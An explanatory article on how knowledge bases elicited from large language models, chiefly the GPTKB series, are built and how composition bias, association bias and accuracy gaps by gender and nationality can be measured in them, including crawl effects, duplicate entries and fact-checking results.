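# Measuring demographic and geographic bias in a knowledge base elicited from a large language model

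## Facts taken from a language model, and what bias in them means

A knowledge base is a database of facts about entities, which are named things such as people, cities, films and companies. It stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Marie Curie, occupation, physicist). Wikidata, the volunteer-edited sister project of Wikipedia, is the best-known public example, with about 113 million entities and 1.62 billion facts. The fixed form makes the contents easy to count. For example, a query can return the number of physicists, or the number of physicists who are women.

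Large language models, the programs behind chat systems such as ChatGPT, also hold facts about the world, but training on text spreads these facts across billions of numerical weights, where no one can count them. Researchers extract them by prompting the model with a name, asking for triples about it, and storing the answer. An elicited knowledge base is a database built entirely from such answers, with no outside documents. Once it holds millions of triples, researchers can ask statistical questions about the people in it, such as how many are American and which occupations are associated with which gender. They can also measure how far the results differ from the world's population, from the people recorded in encyclopedias, or from the text that trained the model.

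### Prepared questions and what they miss

Early work tested models against existing triples rather than collecting new ones from them. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) turned facts such as (Dante, born-in, Florence) into sentences with a word missing, such as "Dante was born in ___", and scored how highly each model ranked the right word among about 21,000 candidates. By their definition, a model knows a fact if it fills the gap correctly. BERT-large, the best of the models they compared, ranked the right word first for 32.3% of about 34,000 facts from Wikidata. A conventional extraction program, which was given Wikipedia sentences expressing those facts, reached 33.8%. BERT's result was surprising at the time because nobody had trained it to store facts.

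*Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of the field, describes this test, called LAMA, as one of the earliest and most widely used of its kind, but reports problems with it. BERT's accuracy dropped steeply when researchers added an irrelevant statement or a negation to the sentence, and some of its correct answers were guesses from shallow cues. Petroni and colleagues had already noticed that wording affected the results, and treated their scores as a lower bound on the model's factual knowledge.

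Better wording can fix some of this, but not the choice of questions, because a prepared set reveals only what its author thought to ask. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, call this problem availability bias. They borrow the term from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who used it for the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. When the researchers let a model choose its own relations, they got 24,000 triples about people's hobbies and 84,000 about art styles. A test built from Wikidata would have missed all of these, because Wikidata has neither relation.

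For demographic questions, the problem is worse than a few missing topics, because whoever writes the question set chooses the people in it. If the questions come from Wikidata, the share of women among those people depends on Wikidata and the sampling, not on the model's answers. Such a test can show whether a model gets the birthplaces of Polish physicists right, but not how many Polish physicists it would name unprompted.

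The alternative is to leave the prompt open. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) contrasts the question "What is the birth date of Martin Luther King?" with the request "Tell me everything you know about Martin Luther King". The question tests one fact, whereas the facts that appear in response to the request depend on the model, so the answer may include an occupation but omit a gender. An early example of the open approach is *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (Cohen, Geva and colleagues, 2023), which started from a single entity such as Alan Turing and prompted GPT-3 for facts about it, then for facts about the entities in its answers. One stated reason for doing this was to let people inspect the biases a model encodes. Between 82% and 92% of the resulting facts were correct, but the graphs averaged only about 70 triples for each starting entity,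 which is far too few for counting nationalities.

Open prompts shift the selection of facts from the experimenter to the model and the prompt. When Giordano and Razniewski compared 20 models' open-ended answers with reference facts from Wikipedia and the web, no model recovered more than 35% of those facts. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, compared with at most 16 of 100 entities in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training has made it return less about people. Because an elicited knowledge base records what a model produces under one particular prompt, a person's absence from it is weak evidence that the model holds nothing about that person.

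### The GPTKB series

The main elicited knowledge bases large enough for demographic counting are the three versions of GPTKB, from a group centred on TU Dresden. Hu and colleagues built the first in 2024. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used the same method on a stronger model, and *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) changed the method to distinguish entities with the same name. Each run started from one entity, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and repeatedly expanded to entities named in the model's answers.

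| Version | Model | Year | Entities | Triples | Cost of model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB v1 | GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 2.9 million | 101 million | $3,500 |
| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 6.1 million | 100 million | $14,136 |
| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1, with GPT-5-mini for sorting out names | 2026 | 1.6 million | 38.5 million | $6,992 |

Hu and colleagues estimate that v1 cost about $0.0001 per correct triple, compared with an earlier estimate of $2 to $6 per triple for knowledge bases that people build by hand. But the runs took a long time, with the first lasting 27 hours, the second 18 days and the third 70 days.

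The sizes in the table are a poor guide to how much each model holds, since they depend on where a run stopped and how it handled duplicate names. The number of triples per entity also varies, from about 35 in version 1 to about 16 in version 1.5 and about 38 in version 2.0. A shorter list of facts about a person is less likely to include a nationality or gender, which affects counts of those attributes. Differences between versions therefore reflect both the change of model and changes in how the facts were collected.

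### Why not just ask?

Asking a language model whether it holds more information about men or women takes less work than eliciting a hundred million triples to find out. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT three questions about its own knowledge, then counted the same things in GPTKB v1.5.

When asked how many individual persons it knew, ChatGPT answered that it did not "know" any, then guessed "millions to billions". The knowledge base contains 1,200,692. ChatGPT also said it knew more males than females, but the base has 1.16 female values for every male one. Finally, it said it probably knew more about Chinese entities than Canadian ones, but Canadian entities outnumber Chinese ones in the base by 3.29 to 1.

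The wording of the replies gives a good idea of what went wrong. The reply on gender included an admission that there was no built-in count, followed by an inference from the public sources behind the model. The reply on China relied on the claim that China has more documentation. Both are sensible inferences about the world's documents, not readings of the model's contents, and they are false of what GPT-4.1 produces when someone prompts it entity by entity.

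This test was a single conversation, and Ghosh and colleagues do not name the model that ChatGPT was running, so the replies may not have come from GPT-4.1. The gender count also covers only entities with a stated gender, which most people in the knowledge base lack. Still, direct questioning looks worse in light of later evidence. In GPTKB 2.0, Hu and colleagues count about twice as many men as women, so the same reply would have been correct about GPT-5.1. It would have been correct only by luck, because a reply based on general reasoning about sources cannot reflect a difference between two models.

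### Knowledge or belief

"Knowledge" is a loose term for the contents of these databases, because some of the triples are false and some contradict each other. Marriage is symmetric, but only about 8,000 of the 318,000 spouse triples in GPTKB v1 have a counterpart in the other direction.

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) work out what five philosophical definitions of knowledge would require of a language model. Most require a known statement to be true, and some add a justification or consistency with the model's other statements. The least demanding, which they label g-knowledge, requires only that the statement belong to the model's "knowledge bank". On its most extreme reading, a model knows whatever it outputs. Because GPTKB v1 contains false and inconsistent statements, Hu and colleagues classify its contents as g-knowledge. They call it a "knowledge base"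 because that is the field's term, but consider "belief base" equally appropriate. Cohen and colleagues had earlier made a similar distinction, calling whatever a model states a belief and only true beliefs knowledge.

The looser sense of "fact" is more useful for measuring bias. If a model invents a Canadian hockey player, he still counts as a Canadian in the knowledge base, and if the model invents Canadians more readily than Kenyans, that is part of the skew worth measuring. But the count alone does not show how many real Canadians the model has facts about. Finding that out would require checking which of the people counted exist.

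### Three kinds of bias

"Bias" covers several different faults in such a base, and they call for different calculations.

A knowledge base has composition bias when a group's share of its entities differs from the group's share in a baseline, the distribution chosen for comparison. The representation ratio is the share in the base divided by the share in the baseline, so a ratio of 1 means parity. For example, if 120 of the 1,000 chess players in a base are Norwegian, and Norwegians make up 3% of the players in an international register used as the baseline, the ratio is 12% / 3% = 4.

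Association bias occurs when an attribute such as occupation is more strongly or more weakly tied to gender or nationality in the knowledge base than in the baseline. Suppose a base contains 500 women and 500 men, matching an evenly split population, and lists 50 of the women and 2 of the men as nurses. A woman in the base is then 25 times as likely as a man to be a nurse. If the figure in that population's employment records is 8 times, the base exaggerates a real link. Counting gender and occupation separately would not reveal the exaggeration.

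An accuracy gap is a difference between groups in how often the facts about them are wrong. Suppose someone checks the birth years of 100 Dutch painters and 100 Peruvian painters against museum catalogues and finds 10 errors in the first set and 30 in the second. The accuracy gap would be 20 percentage points, even if both groups were represented in perfect proportion. Measuring this gap requires checking individual facts against an outside source, while the other two measurements need only totals.

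In the first two cases the size of the bias, and sometimes its direction, depends on the baseline, so a bias figure has no definite meaning unless its baseline is given. Ghosh and colleagues cite a female-to-male ratio of about 0.2 for Wikidata and just under 1 for the world's population. An elicited base with equal numbers of women and men would nearly match the world's population, but compared with Wikidata, it would have about five times too many women relative to men.

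A difference from the baseline does not by itself show that anything is wrong. A correct list of popes contains only men, which is very different from the general population. Whether a difference is a fault depends on what the knowledge base is for. Ghosh and colleagues find that English-speaking countries account for almost 44% of the nationalities in GPTKB v1.5, and call this "not alarming" because it reflects the training corpus. That view is reasonable for someone studying how a model reflects its training text, but someone who wanted an even-handed directory of the world's notable people would have grounds to object to the same figure.

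### Who could be affected

Whether a skew in the facts is a fault matters in practice once other people use them. AI systems have long used general knowledge bases as components, and Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) offer the one from *GPTKB 2.0* as a full download and through a website that answers questions in plain English. A user who asked the website for notable surgeons would get a list that reflects any skew in the knowledge base, and might reasonably assume that the list represents the profession.

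The same website links names in a user's text to entries in the base. When several entries share a name, the program initially ranks highest those that appeared most often under that name while the base was growing, though context can change the ranking. An obscure person with a famous namesake therefore starts at a disadvantage, and a person with no entry cannot be linked correctly. If a model returns little about people from some country, they would face both problems more often. Factual errors do a different kind of harm by attaching a false spouse or occupation to a real person.

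Hu and colleagues, who built the knowledge base, caution against using v1 unreflectively, and the main paper on version 2.0 acknowledges that the knowledge base may carry over social biases from the model. People who only talk to the chatbot can also encounter these biases because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, any task a language model performs builds implicitly on the facts it holds.

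## How the facts are elicited and who gets included

A count of nationalities or genders in GPTKB covers only the people whom the construction process reached, so any preference in that process carries over into the count. The process is a crawl, much like the way a search engine discovers web pages by following links, except that the links are names in the model's answers. All three versions use roughly this loop:

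1. Take the first name in a queue. At the start, the queue holds only Vannevar Bush.
2. Prompt the model for triples about that name.
3. Pick out the objects that are named entities, such as MIT. Dates, numbers and descriptions stay in the knowledge base as plain values.
4. Add any new entity to the end of the queue.
5. Repeat until the queue is empty or someone stops the run.

From Bush, the first run reached MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three.

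### Asking for facts

Hu and colleagues' prompt for version 1 tells the model that the number of facts may be "between 50 to 100 or more" for very popular subjects and as low as 5 or 10 for less popular ones. They added these numbers because the model otherwise returned lists of similar length for everyone, though Einstein should have a much longer one than most people. For version 2.0, they lowered the upper range to between 25 and 50. The model should return an empty list if it does not know the subject. The only fact it must include is the entity's type, for example (Marie Curie, instanceOf, person), so it can leave out nationality and gender.

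The number of triples per entity closely follows the numbers in the prompt. In version 1, about 860,000 entities have 10 triples and 66,000 have 50, and most of the others are near one of those two values. In effect, the model treats each subject as either obscure or famous, and gives the famous ones about five times as many facts.

Hu and colleagues did not test whether this favours any nationality or gender, but it easily could. A longer list is more likely to include a person's nationality, and it also names more people, who are then added to the queue. If the model treats American senators as more popular than Indian politicians of equal standing, the Americans gain in both ways.

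Chance also affects the length of the list. When Hu and colleagues repeated the prompt for Vannevar Bush 100 times, 52 of the answers averaged 21 triples and 32 averaged 38. The length also depends on the model. In a test on 100 entities for version 2.0, GPT-5.1 returned a median of 47 triples, GPT-5-mini 33 and GPT-5-nano only 8. The exact numbers in the prompt may matter less. Giordano and Razniewski found that asking three models for increasing numbers of facts had only a limited effect on the trade-off between accuracy and coverage.

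### Recognising names

A language model also carries out step 3, classifying which objects are named entities. Without this filter, early versions of the crawl drifted into vocabulary and translations. In version 1, the model classified each phrase on its own. In version 2.0, it is also given the triple. This helps with phrases such as "01099", which is a postcode in a triple about a district of Dresden but a band in a triple about one of its members.

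Version 2.0 prompts the model to judge whether a phrase is an English named entity in Latin script. Taken literally, this would exclude a person whose name the model had written in Arabic or Chinese characters. The loss may be small, because a model answering an English prompt will usually write the name in Latin letters. In a test of 100 phrases, GPT-5-mini recognised 93% of the real entities, but Hu and colleagues do not say whether it missed foreign names disproportionately.

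All the prompts are in English, and most of the output is too. Ghosh and colleagues ran a language detector over version 1.5 and classified 91.5% of the content as English. Of the paths they followed from an English entity to a non-English one, only 22.6% returned to English. For Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew entities, the figure was below 10%. They conclude that much of the model's non-English knowledge forms separate clusters with dense internal links.

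Such clusters could put some countries at a disadvantage. If few links lead into them from English entities, a crawl that starts in English will reach them late and may stop before covering them. This is only a possibility, because Ghosh and colleagues measured the paths out of the clusters but not into them. The language of a triple is also a poor guide to nationality, since a Japanese physicist whom the model describes in English counts as English content. Later sections discuss whether prompting in another language changes the gender or country results.

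### Who gets a link

The crawl can find a person only if the model names them in an answer about something else. Suppose the model could list ten correct facts about an obscure Bolivian sculptor, including that she was born in La Paz. When asked about La Paz, it will probably name a few famous residents and leave her out. If no other answer mentions her, she never enters the queue, and the knowledge base contains nothing about her.

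In GPTKB 2.0, 885,218 entities (55.6% of the total) occur only once. Most of these would probably have been left out if the model had given a single different answer.

Well-connected people have more chances to be included. As a rough illustration, suppose that each possible mention of a person has a 30% chance of appearing in a given run, independently of the others. Someone with one possible mention has a 30% chance of inclusion, while someone with ten has a 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%, chance. So if the model rarely connects members of some group with well-known people and institutions, the crawl will miss more of them than of a better-connected group, even if the model holds as many facts about both.

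The GPTKB papers do not measure this effect for any nationality or gender. One could measure it by taking names from several countries' biographical dictionaries, prompting the model about each person directly, and counting how many of the people it can describe are missing from the knowledge base.

*Probing the Knowledge Boundary* (2026) describes another method, which explores a model without following links. It divides a subject into a tree of increasingly narrow topics and prompts the model about each one, to reach knowledge beyond the dominant concepts. A branch for Bolivian sculptors would probably find the woman from La Paz, but the number of Bolivians found would depend on how finely the tree divided Bolivia, which is a different selection effect.

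### Where the crawl stops

New names go to the end of the queue, so the crawl proceeds breadth-first, layer by layer, covering everything one link from Bush before anything two links away. Versions 1 and 1.5 stopped at the tenth layer. By then, the version 1 run had asked the model about 5.8 million names and received a non-empty answer for 2.9 million.

The version 2.0 run prompted the model on roughly 1 million of its 1.59 million entities. The other 590,000 or so have a name and a one-sentence description, but no triples of their own. The published average of 38 triples per entity therefore covers only the prompted entities, and the average across all 1.59 million is 24. Any people among the unprompted entities have no triples stating their nationality or gender, or even identifying them as people, so demographic queries miss them.

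Stopping the crawl early favours entities close to the seed. Hu and colleagues measured part of this effect in version 1. The share of entities that also exist in Wikidata fell with depth, to just over 20% in layer ten, and the mix of entity types changed, with awards becoming common only in later layers. A crawl stopped at layer five would therefore have contained a different set of entities.

The published analyses do not break down nationality or gender by layer, but Hu and colleagues recorded the layer of every entity in version 1.5. A query could therefore show whether the American share was still changing between layers eight and ten. If it was, the reported share depends partly on where the run stopped.

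### Merging names

Versions 1 and 1.5 identify each entity by its name alone, so during the crawl "John F. Kennedy" and "John Fitzgerald Kennedy" are two entities, each with its own prompt. After the crawl, a program merges relations and classes with similar names. This reduced the number of classes from 103,000 to 4,715 in version 1 and from 220,000 to 32,000 in version 1.5.

Version 1 has a stricter rule for people, merging two entries only if they have the same birth date, similar names and at least 30% of their triples in common. An entry without a birth date can never meet this rule, so duplicates of thinly described people may be more likely to remain. The procedure does nothing to correct the opposite error, in which two people with the same name share one entry, so a country where shared names are more common will lose more people. Both effects are plausible, but Hu and colleagues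 report no figures for them by country.

Version 2.0 disambiguates entities during the crawl. Each time the model names an entity, the program finds the five existing entities with the most similar names. GPT-5-mini then uses their descriptions and the triple containing the new mention to determine whether the mention refers to one of them. If none matches, GPT-5.1 writes a one-sentence description of the new entity, and a second check compares this with the descriptions of existing entities that have exactly the same name.

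The description later goes into the prompt for facts, so that a request about the film *Munich* does not return facts about the city. This procedure turned 2.3 million names into 1.59 million entities, including 131,990 that share a name with at least one other. The next section covers how often the procedure makes mistakes.

Disambiguating entities during the crawl also changes which ones are included, because duplicates no longer use up prompts. Hu and colleagues ran the old and new methods on the topic of ancient Babylon until each had about 2,700 entities. The new method had recorded 883 entities under a total of 4,670 names, and the old method had reached only 447 of those 883. Some of the demographic difference between versions 1.5 and 2.0 could therefore come from the change in procedure.

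The new method may have a bias of its own. When GPT-5-mini answers that it is unsure, the mention is not linked to any entity. This seems most likely to happen to obscure people who appear in uninformative triples, though again there are no figures by group.

### Running the same crawl again

Because of the cost, nobody has repeated a full GPTKB crawl to see whether the same people turn up. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) repeated much smaller crawls. They adapted the version 1 prompts to keep the model on one topic, either ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* or the DAX 40 index of German companies. They ran GPT-4.1-mini ten times on each topic with identical settings. The study, including the variations below, cost about $80 in OpenAI fees.

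All 30 runs ended on their own. They found an average of 1,670 entities for Babylon, 163 for the series and 274 for the DAX, with standard deviations of only 12% to 18% of the mean.

The entities varied much more. Giordano and Razniewski measured the overlap between two runs with the Jaccard similarity, the number of entities found in both runs divided by the number found in either. It averaged 0.33 for Babylon, 0.41 for the series and 0.51 for the DAX. For two runs of equal size, a Jaccard similarity of 0.33 means that about half the entities in each run also appear in the other.

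Some of the mismatch is only in wording, since "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk" count as different entities. Giordano and Razniewski also matched names with nearly the same meaning, using a program that compares texts numerically, and 58% of the Babylon entities then had a match in another run.

They then changed one setting at a time, using Babylon as the topic:

| What changed between runs | Finished | Mean entities | Jaccard similarity | Entities with a close match |
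|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 of 10 runs | 1,670 | 0.33 | 58% |
| Seed entity | 10 of 10 runs | 1,683 | 0.33 | 58% |
| Temperature raised from 0 to 1 | 10 of 10 runs | 1,706 | 0.32 | 57% |
| Prompt language, with output translated into English | 7 of 10 runs | 3,896 | 0.06 | 28% |
| Model (only those that finished) | 3 of 6 models | 1,122 | 0.27 | 50% |

Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Raising it made almost no difference, and the runs differed substantially even at zero.

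Language made the largest difference. The Turkish run found 412 entities, while the Italian one had reached 11,759 when the researchers stopped it after 96 hours. The Italian, German and French runs kept producing longer names for entities they had already found, such as "government of Elam during the Babylonian period" after "government of Elam". Machine translation adds errors, so the overlap of 0.06 probably overstates the difference between languages.

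Three of the models also failed to finish. Llama 4 Scout had produced 440,000 entities on ancient Babylon when the researchers stopped it. The entities included invented Wikidata codes and Iraq's central bank, which dates from 1947.

On the topic of Babylon, it made no difference whether the crawl started from Hammurabi or from a minor goddess. This result bears on the suspicion that starting from an American engineer filled GPTKB with Americans. But the Babylon crawls ran to completion, and the GPTKB runs did not. The Babylon crawls needed about 20 layers, twice as many as GPTKB versions 1 and 1.5 had, so a topic of that size may well be incomplete in both versions.

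When a crawl stops early, the entities nearest the seed are more likely to be included. The experiment does not show how large this advantage is, but it is probably small, because Bush is only one link from hubs like New York and the Second World War, from which a crawl can reach almost anything.

### Stable size, unstable membership

None of these runs measured the share of women or of any nationality. Giordano and Razniewski were testing how stable the content was, and ancient Babylon would be a poor topic for counting nationalities.

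Similar totals do not imply similar shares. Two runs could each find 1,000 people, with 300 women in one and 450 in the other. Low overlap between runs also does not prove that the shares are unstable. Two opinion polls can give the same result with no respondents in common, because each is a random sample of the same population.

But a crawl does not lose people at random. Giordano and Razniewski examined 20 entities that appeared in one Babylon run but seemed to be missing from the next. Five were present under a slightly different name. In ten cases, the entity that should have led to the missing one was also absent, which put everything else that depended on it at risk. If 50 Ghanaian footballers were linked only from their national team's entry, a run that missed the team would lose all 50. The shares of small countries could therefore vary between runs far more than the number of people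 would suggest.

Popular entities were more stable. Giordano and Razniewski measured popularity by the number of statements about an entity in Wikidata. The Jaccard similarity for Babylon rose from 0.22 for entities not in Wikidata to 0.51 for the most popular quarter. This may be because popular entities have more links leading to them, so losing one matters less. The model may also name them more consistently. So if the recorded people from a country are mostly obscure, the list will change more from run to run, though the total number of people may not.

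Giordano and Razniewski recommend ensembling, or combining several runs and keeping only what recurs. When they kept only the entities common to three Babylon runs, the rate of close matches between the resulting sets rose from 58% to 75%, but each set shrank from the roughly 1,670 entities of a single run to between 564 and 689. For their published versions, they kept every triple that appeared in at least three of the ten runs.

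Keeping only what recurs across repeated runs is a sensible way to find a model's most dependable facts, but it is risky for measuring demographic shares. Because popular entities recur more often, the filter removes obscure people first and could shift the shares towards whichever groups have the most famous members. It would be safer to calculate the shares in each run separately and report how much they vary, starting with ten small crawls on a topic that includes many people, such as Olympic athletics. Even then, if every run overlooks the same people, the shares will be wrong despite varying little between runs.

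### Whether another model would choose the same people

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, ran a similar crawl in which the model writes encyclopedia articles instead of triples, and the links in each article supply the next subjects. They started GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and a DeepSeek-V3 model from the subject Vannevar Bush and compared the first 120,000 articles from each. Only 20,417 subjects appeared in all three collections, which is 17% of each collection and 7.3% of the subjects covered by at least one model. When they restricted the models to a single topic, the average Jaccard similarity between pairs of models was still only 0.17 to 0.22.

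Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the models differ in what they know. They rule out noise from the crawl because, in Giordano and Razniewski's experiments, changing the seed caused no more variation than repeating the run. But repeating the run also caused a lot of variation. Three identical runs of GPT-4.1-mini on Babylon had about 640 entities in common, or 38% of an average run, so most entities in an average run were missing from at least one of the other two.

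The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Babylon crawls finished and the LLMpedia comparison stopped at 120,000 articles. Still, it is more reasonable to compare the 17% with 38% than with 100%. The models probably differ, but by less than the 7.3% suggests.

Some of the gap comes from the routes the crawls took. *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a companion paper about the project's website, traces how each model's crawl reached the Association for Computational Linguistics. GPT-5-mini's went through an educational research association, DeepSeek's through a federation of computing societies, and Llama's through the computer scientist Calvin Mooers. Each route passes through other subjects, and small early differences can lead to very different collections by the time the crawl stops. Separating this effect from differences in knowledge would require running one model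 three times from the same seed and stopping each run at the same size.

The low overlap means that different models would not produce the same set of people. The demographic shares could still be similar, just as two polls can agree without sharing respondents. The reversal of the gender ratio between versions 1.5 and 2.0 is more direct evidence that the shares may depend on the model, though the crawl also changed between those versions.

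## Turning triples into shares: values, duplicates and errors

A finished crawl is a long list of triples. Turning it into a statement such as "30% of the people are American" requires choosing what to count, deciding which values mean the same thing, and accounting for duplicate entries and false facts. Each of these steps can change the percentage.

### What to count

The simplest unit to count is the entity, with each person counting once. Counting triples instead gives a person with 40 facts the same weight as ten people with 4 facts each. A third option is to count links, which are triples that have the person as their object. For example, (Pierre Curie, spouse, Marie Curie) is a link to Marie Curie.

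In this invented knowledge base of 100 people, the three units give very different shares:

| Nationality | People | Triples about them | Links to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 40 (40%) | 1,600 (64%) | 400 (80%) |
| Indian | 40 (40%) | 600 (24%) | 75 (15%) |
| Kenyan | 20 (20%) | 300 (12%) | 25 (5%) |

The knowledge base contains as many Indians as Americans, but the model lists 40 facts about each American and 15 about each Indian, and other entries mention Americans far more often. All three columns are correct, but composition bias concerns the people column. The triples column measures how much the model states about each group, and the links column measures roughly how often someone browsing the knowledge base would come across its members. The 64% is not comparable with a population share, which is a share of people.

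It is easy to confuse counts of triples with counts of people. Ghosh and colleagues count 1,236,491 nationality triples in GPTKB v1.5 but only 1,200,692 people. Even if every person had a nationality, about 36,000 triples would have to be second nationalities or belong to something other than a person, such as a fictional character. Ghosh and colleagues do not say whether their nationality percentages are shares of triples or of people, though their phrase "all nationalities" suggests triples. The difference is larger for occupations, where an actor who also sings, writes and produces may count four times. There are 1.96 million occupation triples, or about 1.6 per person.

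Databases like this one answer queries in SPARQL, a language in which the user writes triples with gaps and the database finds everything that fits. A query for the number of distinct people of each nationality looks roughly like this:

```
SELECT ?nationality (COUNT(DISTINCT ?person) AS ?people)
WHERE {
  VALUES ?class { gptkb:person gptkb:human }
  ?person gptkbp:instanceOf ?class .
  ?person gptkbp:nationality ?nationality .
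}
GROUP BY ?nationality
ORDER BY DESC(?people)
```

The words with question marks are the gaps. The VALUES line covers both classes that version 1.5 uses for people, "person" (1,061,852 entities) and "human" (138,840). The next two lines match anything that belongs to either class and has a nationality, and the last two group and sort the results.

With DISTINCT, the query counts each person once per nationality, even if the model has put them in both classes. The published total of 1,200,692 people is the sum of the two class counts, so it counts anyone in both classes twice.

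The sketch uses readable names, but GPTKB 2.0 uses codes, which a user has to look up first. In Hu and colleagues' examples, E14 is the United States and P22 is the relation notableFor.

Each share is a count divided by the number of distinct people with at least one nationality. This excludes people with no nationality, which distorts the shares if those people are not a random selection. The section on gender discusses this problem again.

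### Cleaning the values

The query returns raw values rather than countries, so one country can appear under several values. Hu and colleagues print as an example the version 1 entry for the cartoonist Jorge Cham, which gives his nationality as the plain text "American". If another entry links to the entity United States instead, the query lists the two as separate nationalities. Ghosh and colleagues therefore counted "United_States" as American and "English" as British.

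The notes to their nationality table mention no other merges. Merging variants only for large countries would exaggerate those countries' lead. Suppose 900 people have the value "American", 100 "United States", 60 "Indian" and 40 "India". Americans outnumber Indians by 10 to 1, but merging only the American values makes the ratio 1,000 to 60, or almost 17 to 1. Mapping every value above some small frequency to a country code is safer, as is publishing the mapping with the number of values it leaves out.

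Version 2.0 merges some equivalent labels during the crawl, including 128 for the single entity United States of America. But it does not merge values in the 22.6 million triples that end in plain text, dates or numbers, so "American" may still appear separately from the country.

Some of the choices have no neutral option. If English counts as British, then Scottish and Welsh should too, and the baseline has to be the population of the United Kingdom, not of England. Marie Curie was both Polish and French. Counting her fully under each country makes the shares add up to more than 100%. Counting only the first value listed favours whichever nationality the model tends to output first. Counting her as half a person under each country avoids both problems, though fractional counts look odd in a table of people.

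Historical states are harder to classify. Immanuel Kant was a Prussian from Königsberg, now Kaliningrad in Russia. He counts as Russian under a rule based on present-day territory and as German under one based on language. Such cases are probably common, since almost a quarter of the 2.7 million dates in version 1.5 fall in 1917 or earlier. Counting only people born after, say, 1950 makes sense for a comparison with today's populations. For a comparison with an encyclopedia, "Prussian" can remain a separate value in both datasets.

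Filling in a missing nationality from the birthplace changes what the count measures. The entry for Cham, for example, gives his birthplace as Panama, so this method would count him as Panamanian.

Not everyone in the class "person" is a real person. Ghosh and colleagues found more than 4,000 family triples in version 1.5 that connect a fictional character to a human or the reverse. One links Alexander Hamilton, the character in the play *Hamilton*, to his wife Eliza, who is classed as a person because the prompt contained only her name and the model described the more prominent bearer of that name. Excluding the 93,779 entities with the class "fictional_character" would not remove her. These cases are few among 1.2 million people, but family triples can reveal only some of the confusion between fictional characters and real people.

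Occupations contain stranger values. Ghosh and colleagues list "cryptocurrency" (48) and "casino" (40) among the most frequent professions with no women, and "beauty_pageant" (226) and "softball" (153) among those with no men. "Softball" presumably means a softball player, so one can map it to that. "Casino" could mean an owner, a croupier, or a building that the model misclassified, and one can only find out by reading the entries. These values hardly affect overall totals, but they can take up places in lists of extreme cases like this one. Job titles that imply a gender, such as "actress", are a separate problem for the section on occupation.

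Relation names need the same attention. Version 2.0 has 207,633 relations. When Hu and colleagues checked samples by hand, 89% of the merges and 91% of the separations were correct. A query for "nationality" would therefore miss anyone whose nationality is stored under an unmerged relation such as "citizenship". Merging too much also causes errors, as when version 1.5 merged "founder" with "founder of" and reversed the meaning of some triples.

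### Duplicate people

A person with two entries counts twice. In version 1.5, Ghosh and colleagues found 112,000 entities that the model's output links to 124,000 others through relations such as alsoKnownAs, so at least 2% of the entities are duplicates. The real figure is probably higher, because this method finds a duplicate only where the model's output includes the alias.

In version 2.0, the 2,316,275 labels became 1,592,185 entities, a reduction of 31%. The reduction is much larger for some queries. For example, the Eurozone would have 365 members if each label counted as an entity, but it has 30 in version 2.0. Hu and colleagues give the real number as 21 and attribute the remaining excess to the difficulty of telling countries from their governments.

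They checked 100 cases of each kind of decision by hand:

| Decision | Correct | Result of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Merge a mention with an entity of the same name | 98 | Two entities become one |
| Merge a mention with an entity of a different name | 91 | Two entities become one |
| Keep entities with the same name apart | 100 | One entity becomes two |
| Keep entities with different names apart | 95 | One entity becomes two |

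One of the wrong merges combined two women called Eleonora Gonzaga. The first was the mother of a sixteenth-century duke of Urbino, and the second became Holy Roman Empress a century later.

Hu and colleagues measured the 91% on a sample of mentions, most of which refer to well-known entities. A wrong merge may therefore attach one stray fact to a famous person without removing anyone, so the 91% does not mean that 9% of entities have disappeared. The 95% is easier to interpret because it comes from a sample of 100 entities, 5 of which had a duplicate. With a sample of that size, the true duplicate rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Hu and colleagues compared each entity only with the 20 most similar names, so they could have missed a pair like Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens. Their samples also included every type of entity, so the rate for people may be different.

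Duplicates do not change the shares if every group has the same average number of entries per person. If 250 of 1,000 people are American and average 1.10 entries each, while the others average 1.02, the knowledge base has 275 American entries and 765 others. The American share then rises from 25% to 26.4%. So duplicate rates of a few percent have only a small effect on shares, even when they differ between groups, and cannot explain a country having several times its expected share. However, duplicates always inflate totals, such as the number of Kenyans in the knowledge base.

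It is hard to guess which groups have more duplicates. Famous people go by more names, which would inflate the count for countries with many celebrities, but names from Arabic, Russian or Chinese have several English spellings, as with Gaddafi and Qaddafi. In versions 1 and 1.5, shared names lower the count instead. One could correct for duplicates by sampling, say, 200 people of each nationality, searching for second entries, and dividing each country's count by its average number of entries per person.

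### How many of the facts are true

Ghosh and colleagues rate 75% of the triples in version 1.5 as true, or 80.5% including those that are only plausible. For version 2.0, Hu and colleagues report 94.5%. The figures for the two versions come from different tests, so the higher figure for version 2.0 may not reflect an improvement.

For version 1.5, Ghosh and colleagues sampled 100 triples from each layer of the crawl after the seed. A program searched the web for each triple's subject and object, and another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged the triple from the top five snippets. For version 2.0, one of the researchers judged 200 random triples, also using web evidence. A second researcher judged 100 of those triples, rated 90% of them as true, and agreed with the first researcher on 90.

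Hu and colleagues also had a language model judge 1,000 triples. This judge wrote its own search queries and saw the one-sentence description of each triple's subject, and it rated 92.8% of the triples as true. Without the description, the rate fell to 80.0%. The description matters because a triple about "John Martin" could be true of one John Martin and false of another.

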